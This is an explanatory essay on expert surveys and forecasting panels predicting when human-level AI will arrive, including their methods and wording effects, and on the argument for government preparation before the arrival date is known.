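# Expert Forecasts of AI Progress and the Argument That Underpreparing Costs More Than Overpreparing

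## What is being forecast and what the argument says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually the level at which it can do most of the work that people do. These forecasts matter to governments because they must decide now how much money, staff and legislation to put into preparing for systems that may not exist yet. The forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AI with general human-level ability within one to four years. Researchers who think that today's methods will run into fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

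No one can settle that disagreement before the next budget is due. According to a common argument, a government does not have to settle it in order to know that it should start preparing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rapid progress in AI may well continue, so there is a serious chance that AI will match people at most mental work within a few years.
2. If that happens and a government is unprepared, the harm will be very costly.
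3. Preparing early costs comparatively little, even if the systems come late or never.
4. Preparation takes time, so a government that begins only when the date is clear will finish too late.
5. Therefore a government should prepare before anyone knows the date.

Sarma and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, which is that underpreparation costs more than overpreparation. Underpreparation means having less in place than would have been best, given what AI turns out to do, and overpreparation means having more.

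Premise 1 is only a claim about a chance, so even someone who thinks that human-level AI will probably take until 2060 can accept it. Premises 2 and 3 compare the harm from preparing too little with the harm from preparing too much. Forecasts have little bearing on either premise, because a government could know the exact arrival date and still not know how much damage a lack of preparation would do.

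The word "before" in the conclusion depends on premise 4. If a government could set up everything it needed in a week, it could accept the first three premises and still sensibly wait. Most preparations have a longer lead time, which is the time between deciding on a preparation and having it work. Sarma and colleagues give the example of help for displaced workers, such as better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, which takes years of legislative and administrative work. The conclusion doesn't specify how much to spend, which measures to take, or any schedule beyond "before anyone knows".

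### Capability progress and diffusion

Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through firms, governments and daily life. The two can happen at very different speeds. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then build it into widely used products. Later still, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a far smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

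Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they are about different stages. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, since the first is forecasting a capability and the second its diffusion. The stage also affects how much time there is to prepare. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Job losses come with diffusion, which leaves more time to watch and adjust unless diffusion is very quick.

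In late 2026, AI capability was improving quickly on the tasks that are easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

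On 20 November METR followed with tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models at work inside those companies handle much shorter tasks than the best-known benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

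### AGI and HLMI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches or beats people at most valuable mental work. Each forecast needs an exact test to put a date on AGI, and these tests differ a great deal.

One of the more demanding definitions of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are chosen for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the April and May 2026 round, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human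 labour. The panel forecasts the year in which more than half of the panellists will agree that such a system exists.

In a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey, of 2016, says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept that wording for the 2023 survey. They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI depends only on what machines can do.

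LEAP's AGI differs from HLMI in several ways. HLMI must be able to do every task, including plumbing and surgery, which LEAP leaves out. It must also be cheaper than a human worker, while LEAP's AGI can cost up to five times as much. LEAP's definition is stricter in one respect, because the system must be on the market. HLMI only has to be feasible, even if nobody has built it.

HLMI does not have one fixed meaning. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" in the questions to one group of respondents, and meant doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A second group got the AI Impacts definition.

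Changing the wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2098, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then reviewed it, mistakenly describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues attached the same instruction about feasibility to both questions, and they suspect that some of their respondents overlooked it too.

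Some researchers think AGI already exists if it is defined loosely enough. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said such a system already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small and tells us little about AI researchers as a whole.

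### A forecast as a spread of probabilities

Careful forecasters express a timeline forecast as a set of probabilities rather than a single date, for example a 10% chance that a stated capability will exist by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the three points to estimate the probabilities that person would give for all other years.

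A quantile is the date by which a forecast gives a stated chance of arrival. The 25% quantile is the date by which the forecaster sees one chance in four, and the 50% quantile is the median. Headlines usually carry the median, which on its own leaves out much of what a government needs to know. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who use the same definition of AGI at the end of 2026:

| Chance that AGI exists by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
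|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 35% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Ben | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Ana and Ben both have a median of 2045, but Ana gives a 20% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, and Ben gives 2%. A report that gave only medians would hide this difference. If a government needs four years to build a laboratory that can test such systems, and starts at once, those are also the chances that AGI will exist before the laboratory is ready. Their 25% quantiles differ too, falling in 2032 for Ana and 2039 for Ben if the probability rises evenly between the years in the table.

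Ana also leaves a 25% chance that AGI will not exist even in 2100. She is less certain than Ben, and takes both an early arrival and the possibility that AGI never arrives more seriously than he does. This is one reason to prefer medians to averages. If Ana assigns some probability to "never", her forecast has no average date, but it still has a median.

Forecasters with different medians can agree about the next few years. A third forecaster, with a median of 2070, could give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, five times Ben's figure.

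The AI Impacts researchers combine forecasts by averaging people's probabilities for each year. For Ana and Ben, this gives 11% by 2030, which is neither person's own forecast. The combined curve reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people, but the curve alone does not show how much comes from each.

LEAP's answers give a real example of a spread. Told to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. But the median expert gave only an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by that figure gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are rough estimates because they combine median answers to separate questions. They put the date with even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2050 a reader might take from the headline.

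### Preparation and restraint

Preparation is work done in advance to reduce or respond to harm from advanced AI. It includes the capacity to test AI systems, research on making them safe, defences against their misuse, and income support for people who lose their jobs. After a crisis exercise at RAND, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Infinite Potential* that the US government monitor the proliferation of dangerous AI, improve biological surveillance and early warning, strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence, and write playbooks for using these capabilities in an emergency.

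Restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping the development or release of AI. A government can prepare without it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. They say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress.

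Some proposals fall on the border between preparation and restraint. In July 2026, according to the American policy think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, which would help each side check what the other is doing. Building this capacity is preparation, and only using it to slow research would be restraint.

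A testing laboratory requires money for salaries and equipment. A halt in development deprives people of whatever the halted systems would have done for them in the meantime, and a country may lose its lead if rivals carry on. Premise 3, that acting early is comparatively cheap, is a claim about preparation. Using the same argument for restraint requires a separate case about what would be lost.

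## What surveys of AI researchers predict

The first premise, that AI may well match people at most mental work within a few years, depends on an estimate of the chances, and pollsters have mostly asked AI researchers for one. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

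That date is now mostly of historical interest, partly because of who gave it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. Its attendees probably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. This group also had the highest response rate.

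### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, led by the researcher Katja Grace, surveyed a wider group in 2016 and has repeated the survey three times. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

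These researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The data were about 21 months old by then, and respondents could not take account of models released in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for its 2023 round.

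The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who reply hold different views from the people who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, defends the 2023 rate by describing the steps AI Impacts took to reduce this bias, and notes that another survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. Grace and colleagues also checked who had replied and found that most groups did so at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits an outsider can look up, but it doesn't show whether researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply.

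AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has two versions of the timing question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate the chance of HLMI by given dates. In both versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, so the forecasts leave out the possibility that a war or a worldwide ban stops AI research.

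Grace and colleagues found that researchers predict later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked how likely it is within a fixed number of years than when asked how many years it will take to reach a fixed probability. Someone who answers "25 years" when asked for even odds may put the chance of HLMI within 25 years at only 30%, whereas a person with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. AI Impacts combines the two sets of answers, so its published date falls between the dates that each question would give alone.

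AI Impacts turns each respondent's three points into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump that starts at zero and trails off to the right. The distribution has only two adjustable numbers, one for the hump's shape and one for its scale, so it usually can't match all three points exactly.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. A gamma curve with shape 2 that passes through the 50% point reaches 10% after 8 years and 90% after 58. A curve with shape 2.5 fits the early estimate better, reaching 10% after 9 years, but it reaches 90% after only 53. The analyst has to decide whether the early or the late error matters more.

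AI Impacts' headline date is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that fitting distributions to the respondents' answers and combining them both require judgement calls. An analyst could, for instance, use the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. If five people put the chance of HLMI by some year at 0%, 0%, 10%, 90% and 100%, the average is 40% and the median is 10%. Both are valid summaries, but they give very different impressions of what the five people think.

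### The dates since 2016

Some respondents get a question about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each question reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
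| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates are those that Portfolio reports. For 2022, Grace and colleagues give 2060 instead of 2059, a difference too small to matter.

Researchers' expectations changed little at first, with the HLMI date moving only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports on a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their forecasts of human-level AI had not changed noticeably, although the 2019 respondents expected many narrower milestones to arrive sooner than researchers had expected in 2016.

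The date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The obvious explanation for the first shift is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between those two surveys. Researchers put the date 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024.

Most of this movement probably reflects a real change of opinion, but some could come from a change in who answers, because AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time. In the 2016 round, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. If a growing share of the people who publish at these conferences are from Asia, the combined date could come forward without anyone changing their mind. But a jump of 12 years in little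 more than one year would take a drastic change in the mix of respondents, and the full-automation date also came forward sharply after 2022.

All three revisions to the HLMI date moved it earlier. If researchers had made full use of the evidence each time, later surprises should have moved the date later about as often as earlier. The pattern suggests that they have updated too slowly, which would make the 2042 date too late as well. However, three revisions are not many, and the next one may not go the same way.

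### Why automating every occupation comes 56 years later

Researchers put full automation decades later than HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with what the terms mean. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, and could come earlier, since there are tasks that nobody does for a living. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording may account for part of it.

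The occupation date was later in all four rounds, by between 56 and 105 years, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Greater scepticism among the researchers who got the occupation question doesn't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and answered about when employers will replace workers. This could explain some of the gap, since adoption takes time. But respondents would have had to overlook the instruction much more often when the question mentioned occupations, and to expect a very slow rollout. Even if everyone had answered the occupations question about adoption, the gap would imply that the last employer starts using machines 56 years after they can do any job more cheaply than a person.

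A better explanation may be that the word "occupation" makes people think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Before the question about all occupations, respondents give dates for several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. After thinking about that occupation, they will probably give a late date for all occupations. Taken literally, "every task" is just as demanding, but it is abstract and easy to read as "nearly everything".

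In another survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that people are paid to do machines would be able to perform. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of machines handling 90% of those tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance of them handling 99% within 50 years. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. If people who see the HLMI question picture something like 90% of tasks, while people who see the occupation question picture the final 1%, we should expect a gap of several decades between their answers.

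No one has yet shown that asking about particular jobs first causes the gap between the HLMI date and the date for all occupations. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about all occupations without the earlier questions. If their answers moved close to the HLMI date, the earlier questions would explain most of the gap.

An analyst has to choose how to handle two sets of answers to nearly the same question. The 2022 results post, *2022 ai expert survey results*, notes that its 2059 date leaves out the answers about full automation, which gave later dates. Press reports usually leave those answers out too, but without saying so. Adamczewski argues for pooling both sets. In his version of the 2023 results, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The figure usually reported from the same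 survey is a 50% chance by 2047.

Pooling is the more honest choice, because the data give no reason to prefer the HLMI answers to the others. The pooled figures also show wide disagreement. A quarter of Adamczewski's experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is much smaller for early dates. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, ten years apart, while the 50% dates were 69 years apart. The early dates matter more than the medians for the first premise because it is about the chance of an early arrival, and that chance is 10% by 2037 even on the more conservative question.

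### Whether present methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Researchers who doubt current approaches don't necessarily think AGI is far off, because they may expect someone to find a better approach soon. Answers also depend on what respondents count as current. Companies keep changing how they train their models, and respondents may disagree about whether a new training method is more scaling or a breakthrough.

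The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, conducted online from 1 to 9 October 2026, asked whether AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought it would, 19.4% thought present methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts across many fields.

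Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. These groups total 68 people, and 54 people said AGI needs a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Unless they were confused, they either expect the breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened. So the majority who said a breakthrough is needed can't be counted as a majority who expect AGI to arrive late.

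Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, the 52.4% would carry a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points each way, so the true share could be below half. But Cybernews used a convenience sample. Anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even one that wasn't peer reviewed, could qualify, and there is no way to calculate how far such a group differs from the field.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, only 34% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said the same of faster progress. Researchers may have become more worried in the 22 months between the two surveys, or the results may differ because the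 surveys used different wording and reached different people. A sample of 103 volunteers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Even the AI Impacts surveys, which are much larger and more careful, miss some of the people whose views a government would most want. They probably underrepresent employees of the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds researchers through publication venues where these companies now publish less. These employees see unreleased models and know which methods are working. But their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress, and they may have joined because they already believed in it. Adding more of them would probably bring the combined date forward, but it isn't clear that this would make the date more accurate.

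Who counts as an "AI expert" can change a survey's forecast by years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees of two broad AI conferences and one on human-level AI, and those at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. Müller and Bostrom relied on an AGI conference, which may have skewed their results in the same way.

Critics have also objected to the wording of the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said that AI Impacts wrote many of them from the point of view of people who worry about existential risk, and that for some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would eventually be built. The objection is stronger against the questions about human extinction than against the timing questions, since respondents who get the fixed-years version can enter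 a chance of zero for every date.

The large effects of wording are a more serious problem for the predicted dates. AI Impacts puts nearly the same question to two random groups from the same population and gets answers 56 years apart. Such a gap would be unlikely if most respondents had already worked out when they expected human-level AI. Many are probably forming an estimate on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Surveying more researchers would not help, because it would reduce random error but not the effect of the wording.

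Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone good at predicting when a new capability will arrive. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. A researcher who works on computer vision may know well why a certain model fails, but the date of HLMI also depends on investment, the supply of chips and progress in subfields that the researcher doesn't follow. People get better at forecasting when they make many predictions and soon find out which were wrong, but they can't practice this way on a question whose median answer is decades away.

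The surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of what will happen. They show that researchers as a group neither dismiss human-level AI as a remote fantasy nor agree that it is a few years off. They also give the first premise some support, since even the cautious question produced a 10% chance by 2037, and its median moved earlier in the later round. But the 10% comes from people with no demonstrated skill at this kind of prediction, so a government should treat it as a reason to take an early arrival seriously, not as a measured risk to put straight into a budget.

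## What standing forecasting panels and prediction platforms predict

A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, about near events as well as distant ones, to try to show who has changed their mind and who is good at forecasting. The AI Impacts surveys can't show either, because they question different researchers each time about events that may be decades away.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical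 forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The institute picked prominent experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, so the panel isn't a random sample of the field. It includes some of the company employees that AI Impacts probably misses. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to show whether people who see unreleased models expect faster progress.

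Most LEAP questions are resolvable, meaning that the institute can later use a written rule to decide the right answer. One question is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Panellists give a median and 25% and 75% quantiles for that share. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, with a 25% quantile of 9%, meaning that the median expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

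The background information given to panellists may affect their answers. For the question about work hours, the institute told them that the current share was 2%, based on an early version of an economics paper. The later version implies about 4.1%. A forecast of 9% is more than four times the first figure but only about twice the second, so some panellists might have answered differently if they had been given 4.1%.

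The Forecasting Research Institute can score its panel because it asks resolvable questions, and some early forecasts already look too low. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in the fourth wave predicted a score on a hard coding test for the end of 2030, and that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

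Panellists also write down their reasons, which can reveal disagreements that don't show up in the numbers. In the same wave, some forecasters attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify it. Two people could therefore give the same figure for data-centre capacity in 2030 but expect opposite things to happen next.

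### When the panel expects AGI

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave even odds of arrival by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The superforecasters' figures imply roughly a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2047, so their unconditional date for even odds is later than 2047.

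The institute will settle the question by asking the panel, because no existing test could determine whether a system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast is therefore partly about the panellists' future opinions. The recorded date for AGI will be later than its actual arrival if they demand years of evidence before agreeing that it exists, and earlier if an impressive product persuades them too easily.

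There is also some doubt about the definition, because the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI differently in a footnote, as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost there. That standard of quality is higher than the main definition's 90th-percentile professional, so a forecaster who had it in mind might reasonably choose a later year.

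Superforecasters now give an earlier AGI date than experts, whereas in the first three waves they expected slightly less progress. The three-year difference is small compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25% and 75% quantiles. But superforecasters also gave an earlier date on another question in the wave, about METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Superforecasters gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. Experts said 2030, and the public said 2037.

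These answers help explain how experts can expect quick progress on software and still put AGI decades away. The median expert gives AI a 50% chance of reliably completing a day's software work by 2030, but expects it to take about 20 more years to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. For someone with that view, good results on coding tests are only weak evidence that AGI is close.

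The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the next wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the chance that a major government will restrict a model's release.

### How panellists changed their minds

In the eighth wave, the institute also repeated a first-wave question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

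Among people who answered both the first and eighth waves, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The average rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 in the first wave and Level 8 in the eighth.

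Because the same people answered both times, the shift can't be due to a change in who answered, which might explain shifts in the AI Impacts surveys. These 264 experts and superforecasters were about two-thirds of the panel's total, and those who dropped out may have changed their minds differently.

The shift is also modest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by as much. Experts overall gave a 32% chance of Level 9 or above in the first wave and 35% in the eighth. They now expect AI to matter somewhat more than they expected in 2025, but most have not gone from expecting an impact comparable to electricity's to expecting one comparable to agriculture's.

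### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The first wave also asked a broad question about AI in 2030, and the institute at first misreported the answers. It described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of that year, whether or not anyone was using it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three similar scenarios in a later study:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review a body of research as well as a capable PhD student, and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
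- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or even days.

LEAP asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

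A predicted share of votes for a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Suppose a panellist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because people will interpret the descriptions differently. Her best estimate of the share is then 22.5% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%). Reporting that share as her probability of rapid progress would more than double her actual figure of 10%.

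In general, if *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* is the share that would choose it if it didn't, then:

predicted share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Forecasters give only the result, so nobody can calculate *p* without knowing *a* and *b*. An answer of 23% implies that *p* is 4% if *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, but 33% if *a* is 70% and *b* is zero.

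After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked the question this way so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It could also have asked for each panellist's own probability without losing that advantage.

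The new wording can't correct the answers already collected. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had given his probability of rapid progress instead of a share of the panel. Others probably made the same mistake, since the scenario descriptions ran to several pages. The average therefore mixes answers to different questions.

The panel's later answers about AGI are another reason not to treat 23% as a probability. They imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, nine years after the scenarios are set. If experts saw a 23% chance of AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030, we would expect a higher figure for 2039. The comparison is rough, because a world could match the rapid scenario best and still fall short of AGI.

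Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes substantial progress. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and make coffee in some homes, and the question had no option for less progress. One of the white paper's authors replied that panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The 28% is therefore hard to interpret, since it may cover anything from no further progress to substantial progress.

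Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and change their forecast at any time. In December 2025, its median date for a reliable, general-purpose household robot was mid-2032, later than the slow scenario's deadline. Metaculus set more detailed conditions, which could account for some of the difference. Its forecasters also decide for themselves whether to take part and which questions to answer, so they are not a sample of any profession.

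### What economists expect AI to do to growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030. This is a better way to ask about the scenarios because the answers are probabilities, though they still depend on how the experts would judge.

Karger and colleagues' final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of those invited finished it, although experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for location and experience, which made little difference to the main results. Only two of the best-known economists remained in the final sample,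 and no adjustment can make up for that.

The average economist gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters expected slower progress, giving 45.0% to the slow scenario and 12.6% to the rapid one, while the public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%. Every group thought the rapid scenario was the least likely.

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress, but the economists' forecasts for growth are close to the recent rate. The US economy grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. The median economist expected 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and the AI specialists (industry and policy together) expected 3.0% in the later period. The economists are still more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, who expect about 2% for 2025–2029.

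In a scenario where AI progress is rapid, the median economist expected economic growth of only 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 and 3.5% in 2045–2049. Superforecasters expected 4.0% in the later period and AI specialists 5.3%. The 2025–2029 forecast is a poor guide to the effects of very capable AI, because the period ends before the scenario's date of late 2030. The later forecasts are more informative because the economy would have had 15 years to adjust by 2045.

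Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow diffusion, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. An extra percentage point of growth is still a large gain if it lasts. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger under the rapid scenario than under the economists' overall forecast.

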